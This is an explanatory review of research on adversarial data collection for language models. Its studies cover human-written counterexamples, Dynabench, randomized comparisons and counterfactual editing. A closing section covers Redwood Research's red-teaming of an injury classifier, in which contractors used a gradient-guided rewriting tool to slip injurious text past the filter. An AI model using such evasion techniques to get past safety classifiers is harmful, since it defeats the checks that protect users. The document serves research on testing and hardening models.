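The questions that beat stronger models shared less wording with the passage. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. More questions also required the reader to recognise a paraphrase or combine several facts.

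Questions written against RoBERTa were harder for people too. Human answers to them scored 73.7 out of 100 for overlap with the writer's answer, compared with 78.5 for questions written against BiDAF. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from unclear questions.

The next table reports the same overlap score for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The search questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset that other researchers collected without trying to fool a model.

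| Training questions written against | Test: new questions that beat RoBERTa | Test: SQuAD | Test: search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 22.1 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF helped almost as much as training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa, so old counterexamples can remain useful for newer models. The BiDAF questions also lowered performance on SQuAD less and gave the best result on search questions. Trying to fool a stronger model seems to push writers further from the questions people normally ask.

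Training on both kinds of data removed the loss on ordinary questions. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SQuAD, it scored 86.3 on ordinary questions and 26.7 on questions that a RoBERTa model had previously answered wrongly. Adding the 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa left the first score almost unchanged, at 86.5, and raised the second to 45.9.

A weak model may be unable to learn from its own failures. After training on questions people had written to make it fail, BiDAF scored only 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions.

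Some of the failures were also specific to one training run. The original RoBERTa got every test question wrong, but when Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with different random settings, it answered about 16 percent of them exactly right. They therefore suggest using several models as opponents, as Nie and colleagues did.

### Small edits that reverse the label

A model trained on difficult examples can still learn a crude rule, such as treating every mention of a minority as hateful. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, tried to prevent this by pairing entries that differ in only a few words. They trained 20 people to write both hateful and harmless text and collected 41,255 entries over four rounds. The writers first tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets.

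From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits of the other half, about 15,000 edits in all. A writer could make a hateful sentence harmless by negating the attack, or by aiming it at the local council instead of a minority. The two versions share most of their words, so a model that reacts only to a slur or a group's name will get one of them wrong. The writers made these edits without seeing the model's predictions.

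The model erred on 54.7 percent of entries in the first round, 34.3 percent in the second and about 28 percent in each of the last two. It wrongly flagged 64.6 percent of the harmless entries in the first round and 23.7 percent in the fourth. The model may have kept improving even though its error rate levelled off, since the writers had gained experience and, from the third round on, took ideas from real hateful posts.

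Vidgen and colleagues kept entries that the model classified correctly, so their tests avoid the selection problem in Nie and colleagues' tests. On the fourth-round test, the original model had an F1 score of 60.9, averaged over hateful and harmless entries. Training on the first round made no difference. Adding the second round raised the score to 74.8, and adding the third raised it to 76.0.

Data from earlier rounds clearly helped with later entries here, but almost all of the gain came from the second round. In that round, the small edits began and the researchers first gave writers a list of known weaknesses to aim at. The researchers also gave second-round data extra weight in training, and the experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed to the gain.

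The project also showed that examples written to fool a model can still be repetitive. In the second round, some writers reused one sentence pattern and changed only the name of the group, partly because this let them exploit the same weakness many times. The researchers banned such templates.

They also found that the model did much worse on entries by writers whose work it had not seen in training. From then on, they tested every model on a mixture of entries by familiar and unfamiliar writers. The checkers agreed less as the entries became subtler. Their agreement on the unedited entries fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

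### Dynabench, the shared platform

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench so that projects like these could share a website and keep adding rounds. It began with language inference, question answering, hate speech detection and judging whether a text is positive or negative. In 2021, they reported about 268,000 examples across these four tasks. Writers could see the probability of each label and which words had most influenced the prediction, and they could explain why they thought the model had failed.

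Kiela and colleagues thought expert linguists would become essential as models improved. They also warned that the same weaknesses could keep returning if a model lost what it had learned in earlier rounds while writers concentrated on a new weakness. They recommended testing each new model on every earlier round as well as on good fixed tests.

The platform then became more general. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload models to the platform, which scored them for memory use and speed as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) describes software for researchers to set up their own tasks.

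Facebook later handed the project to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also runs hardware benchmarks. MLCommons reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. When it announced a 2022 workshop on the method, it cautioned that the examples are often corner cases and that developers should combine them with real-world data.

Some of the best-known later uses of Dynabench did not involve fooling models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used it to have 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and rate the replies. The organisers of a contest for models trained on small amounts of text used it to collect and rank entries, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The contest's 2026 leaderboard is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as Jaap Jumelet's profile there shows.

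MLCommons' undated page *Data-centric ML* lists a sustainable funding model among the aims of the group that runs Dynabench. The group's main scientific question is still whether collecting data with people and models together brings faster progress than the traditional method.

### Tests that the attackers did not write

The largest gains in these experiments appear on tests that the same project collected in the same way as its training data. A model can improve on such a test by learning the habits of one group of writers or the quirks of one task. Results on tests from other sources are more mixed.

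On the Wikipedia comments, the F1 score of Dinan and colleagues' filter fell from 83.3 to 78.0 after three adversarial rounds. Training on ordinary messages instead lowered it to 82.1. The adversarially trained filter caught 86 percent of the offensive comments, up from 82 percent, but only 71 percent of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85 percent.

Nie and colleagues argue that adversarial data also improves results on ordinary inference tests, but in their comparisons with equal amounts of data, the differences were half a point or less, and not all favoured the adversarial data.

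The effects were larger on a set of tests that other researchers had designed to probe particular weaknesses. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, and on antonyms by four to five points. On tests of negation, spelling errors and misleading word overlap, it changed the score by less than one point. In a sample of the writers' successful sentences, 38 percent in the first round and 32 percent in the second depended on numbers or quantities. The improvement therefore carried over to a test by other people, but mainly for a skill that the writers had often targeted.

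Vidgen and colleagues report the most striking result on outside data. They tested their models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people from non-governmental organisations. Accuracy rose from 60 percent for the original model to 95 percent for the last one. But the list of weaknesses that the writers received in the second round largely matched those HateCheck tests, and 21 texts in the two collections were nearly identical. Vidgen and colleagues also point out that HateCheck can show that particular weaknesses are absent, not that a model works well in general. No comparison group wrote the same number of new entries without a model, so careful writers and consistent labels may account for part of the gain.

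The live model may also help by giving workers a better incentive to write carefully, as Kiela and colleagues suggest, which is a simpler explanation than the one its advocates usually give. If so, a bonus for originality might achieve some of the same effect without a model. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign similar writers to work with or without a model and then test the results on data from elsewhere, as a later randomized study did. Wallace and colleagues addressed another gap by running twenty rounds, since none of these four projects ran more than four rounds.

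None of the four projects tested a model that writes whole replies. Nie and colleagues wrote that it was less clear how to apply their procedure to such models. Kiela and colleagues thought writers could simply judge whether a generated answer was good enough, but left the details to further research.

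## The objection that writing to fool a model distorts the training data

In adversarial data collection, people choose what to write about based on the model's mistakes. A writer who notices that the model answers questions about dates correctly will stop asking about dates. The resulting data contain many examples that one model got wrong and few that it got right, although the next model has to learn both. Critics therefore worry that training on such data makes a model worse at handling the inputs people normally send it.

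*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) raises this objection about benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. A test made only of one model's failures can leave out whole skills that the task requires, because that model already had them. It can also give a new model a higher score for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10 percent of questions, but never the same ones. On a test made of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores 100 percent, although the two are equally accurate overall.

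In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects, mostly using a program instead of human writers. The program removed the items that were easy for a chosen model from four existing test sets. The researchers repeated this with 18 models as the filter. On one language-inference test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly all of them dropped several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model as they were. Stronger filters also left a larger share of items on which human labellers had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may be ambiguity.

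There is less evidence on tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues found that Adversarial NLI and the reading questions of Bartolo and colleagues were both harder for every model. As in Nie and colleagues' own results, RoBERTa scored below chance on the two Adversarial NLI rounds written against it. But people had written examples against only two of the 18 models, and Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from those two.

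None of this settles whether the examples are bad for training. A developer can mix them with ordinary data, and the outcome then depends on how much the model improves on some inputs and gets worse on others.

### When the extra data help and when they hurt

Let p be the distribution of use, meaning how often each kind of input x, with its right answer y, comes up in practice. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on one such pair. The developer wants a low average loss in use:

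R_p(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~ₚ [ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Let q be the distribution of the counterexamples, which is concentrated where the current model fails. If counterexamples make up a share λ of the training data, the data follow the mixture (1−λ)p + λq, and training tries to minimise

(1−λ) R_p(θ) + λ R_q(θ).

With unlimited data from p and a training method that always found the best model, no mixture could beat λ = 0, because training on p alone would already make R_p as small as possible. The case for counterexamples therefore rests on real training data being limited. If a construction occurs in one input out of a thousand, 10,000 ordinary examples contain it about ten times. Replacing a tenth of those examples with counterexamples that contain it raises the count to about a thousand.

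To see the trade-off, divide the inputs into those on which the current model fails, which make up a share f of normal use, and all the others. Count each error as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0. Retraining then lowers the average loss under p exactly when

f × (fall in the error rate on the old failures) > (1−f) × (rise in the error rate on everything else).

Suppose f is 5 percent, and retraining cuts errors on the old failures from 100 to 40 percent, which lowers the overall error rate by 3 points. If errors on everything else rise from 0 to 2 percent, they add 1.9 points, and the model is still better overall. If they rise to 4 percent, they add 3.8 points, and the model is worse. The error rate on a test made only of the old failures falls by 60 points in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from that test whether the model has improved overall.

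The gain cannot exceed f, which is small for an accurate model. The gain is even smaller if the writers invent inputs that nobody would send in practice, since fixing errors on those inputs does not improve R_p.

Wrong labels distort the training data further. In a yes-or-no task, suppose that 2 percent of the data have random labels and that the model makes genuine errors on another 1 percent. The model will disagree with about half of the random labels, which adds 1 percent of apparent errors. Half of its apparent errors then come from data it can learn nothing from. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved a general version of this: if the share of randomly labelled items is larger than the error that training normally leaves behind, those items can come to make up a substantial share of the training data. Human checkers are meant to remove them, but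 they agree less as the examples get subtler.

Shirali and colleagues also asked what many rounds can achieve when every label is right. They assumed that writers find exactly the model's errors under p, in their natural proportions, and that training leaves an error rate of up to ε on whatever data it receives. If the starting data resemble p, a majority vote of the models from the first three rounds has an error of order ε², which for ε = 5 percent is 0.25 percent times a constant.

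More rounds may not reduce the error any further. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the vote's error stays at or above ε²/8 however long the process runs, because later models lose what earlier ones had learned. When they simulated the process on a set of images and a set of inference examples, the error levelled off above zero in both, although a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate scheme, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, reduces the error to order ε³ but takes nine rounds. These are worst-case results, so they prove only that a project can stall after three rounds.

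### A randomized experiment on question answering

The sizes of the gain and the loss in the formula have to be measured by experiment. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured both with a comparison that the earlier projects lacked. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA (a related model from 2020), or questions with no model to fool. Everyone worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers composed five questions per passage and highlighted the answers in the text. Base pay was the same in all groups, and writers who faced a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

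The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for each model. If two of a writer's five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the "fooled" set included those two, and the "random" set included two drawn at random from all five. The ordinary set included two drawn at random from the questions that someone had written about the same passage without a model. Each BERT set had 11,330 training questions, and each ELECTRA set had 14,556.

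The writers were trying to fool a model when they wrote the random set, but not when they wrote the ordinary set. The fooled set also came from attempts to fool a model, but the researchers kept only the successful ones. The random set contains some successes by chance, which makes the fooled and random sets somewhat less distinct.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and scored them by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. Adversarial training usually helped on the adversarial tests of Bartolo and colleagues. On questions written to beat RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 21.9 after training on the BERT-fooled set, compared with 12.8 after training on ordinary questions. It scored 21.3 after training on the random set, so here the benefit came from the attempt to fool a model, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

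Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 outside datasets, which include biomedical, news, trivia and textbook questions. On nine of them, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on questions written to fool it. On the biomedical questions, it scored 35.1 with the ordinary set and 23.5 with the adversarial set. The table averages their reported scores across all 12 datasets.

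| Writers' opponent | Model trained | Ordinary set | Random set | Fooled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| BERT | ELECTRA | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 17.2 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 45.6 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 20.8 | 20.1 | 21.0 |

Ordinary questions gave the best average in every row but the last, where the differences are under a point. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the process of writing against a model may matter more than whether the model is fooled. On the outside datasets, though, most of the drop came from discarding the unsuccessful attempts. With BERT as the target, writing questions to fool it lowered the three models' scores by 1.3 to 3 points, and keeping only the successful questions lowered them by another 4.6 to 6.8.

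Wrong answers may explain part of that second loss. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's whole output if at least 20 percent of the checked ones were wrong. When a writer highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will usually seem to have been fooled, so mistakes that this check missed would be concentrated in the fooled set. Nie and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues trained on unsuccessful attempts as well, which is the safer choice on this evidence.

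The losses were smaller when ELECTRA was the opponent. For RoBERTa, the gap between the ordinary and fooled sets shrank from about six points to about two. The reason is unclear. Bartolo and colleagues had found that stronger opponents push writers further from normal questions, which would suggest a larger gap, but ELECTRA was barely more accurate than BERT on the original questions. It is also unclear why BERT averaged 33.2 after training on 11,330 ordinary questions but only 17.2 after training on 14,556, since the same group of people wrote both sets. ELECTRA's scores show a similar drop and RoBERTa's do not, so RoBERTa's results are more trustworthy.

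The questions changed in the way the critics predict. Among 1,130 questions held out from each set, 148 in the ordinary set began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. Writers had probably noticed that BERT handled dates and names well. They instead asked more questions that required numerical reasoning, which made up 7 of 100 sampled questions in the ordinary set, 18 in the random set and 11 in the fooled set.

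That shift helped on one of the 12 outside datasets, DROP, which is largely about arithmetic and counting. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on the random set and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions. DROP's creators had also used a model to screen out easy questions. In terms of the formula, the old failures make up a large share of DROP and a small share of most other datasets.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested a mixture directly. They added each BERT set to 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions, so that the new questions made up about a third of the total. On held-out questions of the original kind, RoBERTa lost at most one point whichever set they added. The 12 outside datasets told the additions apart. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 with the existing questions alone, 47.7 with ordinary questions added, 47.0 with the random set and 42.2 with the fooled set. For BERT, which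 averaged only 20.2 to begin with, every addition helped: the fooled set raised the average to 29.3, the random set to 33.6 and ordinary questions to 35.4. (The published scores for ELECTRA in this setting repeat BERT's almost exactly for the fooled set, probably through a copying error, so they can't be relied on.)

A developer who checked RoBERTa only on the original kind of question would have seen almost no harm from the questions written to fool a model, even though the model's average score elsewhere fell by more than four points. Whether adversarial data raise or lower a model's loss in use depends on how it will be used, and most developers can only guess at that.

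### The reply: twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomized study collected one round of data against models that were not updated. Wallace and colleagues suspected that writers would cover most of the task only over many rounds against updated models.

Running many rounds on a task of normal size would take years, so the researchers shrank the task. They chose ten passages on scientific, biographical, historical and narrative subjects from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and all the training and test sentences were about those passages. In the project's three arms, people wrote with no model, against a fixed model, or against a model that the researchers updated after each round. Each arm produced 11,000 sentences, 550 in each of 20 rounds, and nobody could work in more than one arm. After checking, 7,684 sentences remained in the no-model arm, 7,102 in the fixed-model arm and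 6,911 in the updated-model arm, so the two adversarial arms had less training data.

For the main test, three of the researchers wrote 680 sentences, and five others who had published on language inference wrote 320. None of them had a model to fool. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the team dropped the 21 sentences for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label. The team then used five further labels per sentence to estimate human accuracy at 93.2 percent.

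The model trained on ordinary data led for the first four rounds, then improved little. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model arm was 84.4 percent accurate. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79 percent accurate. The model trained on data from the fixed-model arm finished between the two, significantly ahead of the one trained on ordinary data.

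Wallace and colleagues then compared the sentences from the three arms, and found little sign of the narrowing that Bowman and Dahl had feared.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
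| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only sentence B (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Sentences with over 90% word overlap that are labelled "follows" (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

The last two rows concern known shortcuts. A model can predict the label from the wording of sentence B alone less often in the adversarial arms, and high word overlap no longer makes "follows" more likely. The differences in vocabulary are less impressive, because the updated-model arm has fewer but longer sentences and contains about 8 percent more running text than the ordinary arm, and more text usually means more different words. Compared with ordinary sentences, those in the fixed-model arm were slightly more alike, and only those in the updated-model arm were less alike. This fits the idea that writers who face the same model for 20 rounds can keep reusing their tricks.

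All of these writers had faced versions of RoBERTa, so part of the gain could be specific to that model. The researchers therefore trained a different model, ALBERT, on the data from each arm. It scored 83.1 percent with ordinary data, 84.6 with the fixed-model data and 85.8 with the updated-model data. The order stayed the same, but ALBERT made only about 16 percent fewer errors with the updated-model data than with ordinary data, so about a third of the advantage did not carry over.

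### How far the two results conflict

The two studies share an author, Douwe Kiela, and contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest. Wallace and colleagues kept updating the model, but this could explain only part of the difference in outcomes, because the data they collected against a fixed model also beat ordinary data.

The amount of data per passage differed far more. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, and Wallace and colleagues about 700 sentences. With only three questions, an unusual one replaces an ordinary one that may still be useful for training. With 700 sentences, the ordinary kinds are well covered, and another adds little. In the 20-round project, ordinary data led for the first 2,200 sentences, or about 220 per passage, which is consistent with this explanation. By that measure, the question-answering study stopped far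 short of the point where adversarial data might have overtaken ordinary data. Neither study varied the number of examples per passage on its own, though, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

The two studies also used different kinds of tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested on new passages from 12 other sources, most of which were not written to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues tested on new sentences about the same ten passages. Their result shows that adversarial data can cover a small domain more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that a model gets better outside that domain. The experts had also set out to write challenging sentences, and they took some of their categories from an analysis of Adversarial NLI, which human attackers wrote. A test like that contains more of the inputs on which models fail than normal use does, so f in the formula is large, which favours counterexamples.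 Bowman and Dahl also warn that experts tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies.

Finally, Wallace and colleagues kept the unsuccessful attempts, so the nearest equivalent in the other study is the random set. Training on that set lowered RoBERTa's score on the outside datasets by about one point when writers were trying to fool BERT, and by less when they were trying to fool ELECTRA. On this comparison, the other study found a small loss and Wallace and colleagues found a moderate gain, though the two studies used different tasks and tests.

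Together, the two studies support training on ordinary data first, until adding more stops helping. Adversarial data are then worth adding in a narrow domain if the developer can collect many examples and keeps the unsuccessful attempts, and if checkers confirm the labels. Training a general-purpose model on a single small batch of successful attacks has the worst record.

All the models in these two experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and either chose a label or marked a span of text. Chatbots from 2024 or later are trained on far more text and write their own answers, so the results may not hold for them.

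### Editing examples with no model to fool

Some sceptics accept that ordinary data contain shortcuts and propose removing them without a model in the loop. In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, crowd workers received film reviews labelled positive or negative and rewrote each one to fit the opposite label, keeping it coherent and making only the changes needed. One worker turned a "fascinating" thriller into an "expected" one, and another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and edited reviews together are called counterfactual data, because the edit shows how the text might have read if the label had been different.

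The method targets shortcuts directly. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones, so simple models used both words as evidence. An editor who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place. Once both versions are in the training data, the word occurs equally often with each label and no longer helps the model predict the label.

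BERT scored 90.2 percent on ordinary reviews after training on 3,400 of them, and 88.5 percent after training on 1,700 ordinary reviews and their 1,700 edited versions. With the mixed training set, its score on edited reviews rose from 86.1 to 95.1 percent. Its scores on outside data also rose, from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on Twitter posts and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews. The loss on the original distribution was under two points and the gain on outside data was about four or five, a better tradeoff than adversarial questions gave in the later randomized study. The comparison is loose, however, because judging whether a review is positive is easier than answering questions about a passage.

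The results for language inference were less favourable. In a training set of 8,300 pairs, replacing most of the ordinary pairs with edited ones lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8 to 73.5 percent and raised it on edited pairs from 55.4 to 67.1 percent. The gain again came on the project's own kind of test. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Huang, Liu and Bowman which found, according to its title, that counterfactual inference data "does not yield better generalization" than ordinary data. Editing can also leave detectable patterns in the text. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

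Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the same idea to tests. They asked dataset builders to make small changes to items from their test sets, usually changing the right answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right.

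Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the editing process, because watching a model's answers would bias the edits towards that model's peculiarities. They allowed editors to check a model's answers only on a few early edits, to decide which phenomena to focus on. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25 percent lower on them than on the original tests, even though nobody had been trying to fool a model. For many of the datasets, one person could produce 1,000 items in about a week. A model that fails a contrast set has not learned the distinction, but one that passes may not have learned it either, since nobody can write every possible variant. Bowman and Dahl list contrast sets among the promising ways to repair benchmarks.

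Small edits have limitations too, because they stay close to existing text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) considered most such edits simplistic and had a language model change film reviews more freely. Training on the resulting reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on reviews edited by people.

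Workers can also combine editing with fooling the model. Kaushik and colleagues end their randomized study by suggesting that workers edit existing questions until the model fails, instead of inventing new ones. Each counterexample would then be based on a question that someone had asked for another reason. In their earlier hate-speech project, Vidgen and colleagues came close to this by following adversarial entries with small edits that reversed the label.

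## The view that human attackers are needed against rare, severe failures

When a model is judged by its average loss, correcting an old mistake on one input can offset a new mistake on another. But some mistakes are too severe to offset. A million good answers do not make up for a chatbot helping one person build a weapon. Developers need to know whether such a failure can happen at all, and advocates of human attackers argue that somebody has to search for it.

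Suppose a model fails severely on one output in 100,000, and testers check 30,000 outputs chosen at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − 0.00001)^30,000, or about 74 percent. If the model then produces 100 million outputs in use, it will fail about 1,000 times. Training on ordinary data misses such failures too. Someone who searches for the failure, whether a tester or a hostile user, may find it in an afternoon.

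Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made this case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* and tested it at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They assumed that people could inspect tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions once the model was in use. Their argument requires that people can recognise the failure in whatever an attacker writes, and that the attacks cover the ways the failure can happen. If the attackers overlook a whole family of failures, retraining may make the developer more confident without reducing the danger from those failures.

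### A story generator that must not injure anyone

Ziegler and colleagues used a harmless task to represent a disastrous failure. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and it failed if a character was injured in the new sentence. Injuries counted if they were at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and so did illness and death. No simple program can reliably make this judgment, although most people can make it without special training.

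The generator, which wrote the sentences, was a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers used the attacks to train a separate, much smaller classifier rather than the generator. The classifier estimated the probability that a sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

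To set the threshold, the researchers had contractors compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and chose the strictest setting that barely affected quality. At that setting, the classifier blocked any sentence it scored as more than about 0.2 percent likely to contain an injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers preferred the filtered version 49 to 50 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no loss of quality.

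### Three kinds of attack

The first classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts, each containing three sentences and a continuation. Three rounds followed, each with a different kind of attack.

In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit an excerpt when the score fell below 5 percent and they believed that the continuation contained an injury. This round produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier let through. In the third, contractors used a new tool to rewrite injurious excerpts until the score fell below 5 percent, which added 4,904 examples. Human labellers judged the examples from all three rounds.

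The tool helped in two ways. When a contractor clicked on a word, another language model proposed replacements that would fit the gap, and the tool listed them by how far each would lower the score. It also highlighted the most influential words in yellow. It measured the influence of word i as

s_i = ‖∂f/∂e_i‖,

where f is the classifier's output and e_i is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the classifier. If s_i is large, a small change to those numbers would change the output a lot. The contractor could therefore see which word to change and what to try in its place, and only had to make sure that somebody still got hurt.

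Ziegler and colleagues also tried to have a language model write the attacks. They rewarded it for excerpts on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong. The error was often a false alarm rather than a missed injury, and the excerpts lacked variety. The team dropped the idea without measuring it carefully, and a failure from 2022 is weak evidence about what current models can do.

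### Minutes per successful attack

For the comparison, the researchers trained four classifiers. They trained the first on ordinary excerpts only and added one more kind of attack to the training data for each of the others. Each attack replaced an ordinary excerpt, so all four trained on the same number of examples.

Contractors then attacked all four with the tool for 14 days. Each contractor worked on one classifier a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. They clocked in and out, and the clock stopped after five minutes without activity. They now had to get below the strict threshold of about 0.2 percent, and other people checked that each excerpt contained an injury. The researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks. This is one way to measure time-to-break, the human effort needed to make a system fail. In a smaller experiment,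 contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool.

| Average minutes per successful attack (95% interval) | Trained on ordinary excerpts only | Trained on all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find another failure, and so the wages required. The increase was about as large when attackers worked without the tool, so the last classifier had not merely learned to resist the tool's suggestions. It also caught most of the attacks that had beaten the earlier classifiers, and the attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on those classifiers. This suggests that retraining repaired some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

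Doubling is still a modest gain for a system that must never fail, because a paid contractor with the tool could break the best classifier in under half an hour.

### Why ordinary text could not separate the classifiers

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new excerpts that nobody had written as attacks. People found injuries in 2,447 of them. The four classifiers missed two, three, two and two of these.

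Ziegler and colleagues concluded that training on attacks had not hurt performance on ordinary text, but these counts are too small to show whether it helped. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01 to 0.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a repair had halved the misses, a developer would need a test on which the unrepaired classifier missed nearly 50 injuries. At the rate seen here, the developer would have to label more than two million excerpts.

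There was also little left to improve, because the strict threshold had already removed most of the failures. Without a filter, about 2.4 percent of the generator's sentences described someone being injured. The researchers estimated that this fell to about 3 in 100,000 with the first classifier as a filter and about 2.2 in 100,000 with the last, with wide margins of error on both. The threshold rejected a quarter of the harmless sentences, which mattered little because the generator could always write another. The result may not carry over to a chatbot, which would be useless if it refused a quarter of harmless questions.

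Time-to-break can be measured even when failures are rare, since an attacker produces one every few minutes. But contractors could write any story and any continuation, including ones the generator would never have produced, so a classifier can become harder to attack while failing just as often in use. Minutes of effort are a natural measure of resistance to hostile users, but nobody has a way to convert them into the probability of a rare, unprovoked failure, such as one that occurs in one conversation out of ten million.

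### Whether people recognise the failure

On ordinary text, the first premise held up fairly well. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 excerpts, or 0.39 percent. That rate makes the labellers look somewhat more reliable than they were, because most excerpts contained nothing like an injury. There was about one disagreement for every six injuries found. On adversarial test examples, the labellers disagreed 10.2 percent of the time.

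The attackers' own judgement was less reliable. They were supposed to submit only excerpts they believed were injurious, but labellers agreed with them on 46 percent of the handwritten training examples and 62 percent of the tool-assisted ones. Training on the attackers' judgements would have taught the classifier to flag excerpts that labellers did not consider injurious.

The attacks also became milder as the classifiers improved. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The most severe attack on the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand. The most severe on the last described a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one rater and ten examples per classifier. The attacks may have become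 milder because training had removed the blatant failures, or because contractors were submitting more cases on which people disagree.

People are even worse at recognizing failures that take expertise to judge. An attacker who extracts an answer about chemistry may not know whether it is correct. When Sharma and colleagues had people attack Anthropic's classifiers, they used a language model to list the points a detailed answer should contain and to score each extracted answer by how many it included.

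### The team's reassessment

The second premise held up less well. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, published a reassessment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), he withdrew the positive tone of the team's original announcement and expressed regret for "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". The goal had been a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. But random sampling still found failures, training on attacks had not made those failures rarer, and blatant failures remained.

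A member of the team had needed about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to find such a failure. In the excerpt, a couple talk quietly about walking in a garden, then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 percent and would have let the sentence through. The example shows that thousands of attacks had missed an obvious kind of failure. However, the researcher wrote the continuation himself, so it does not show that the generator would ever have produced it.

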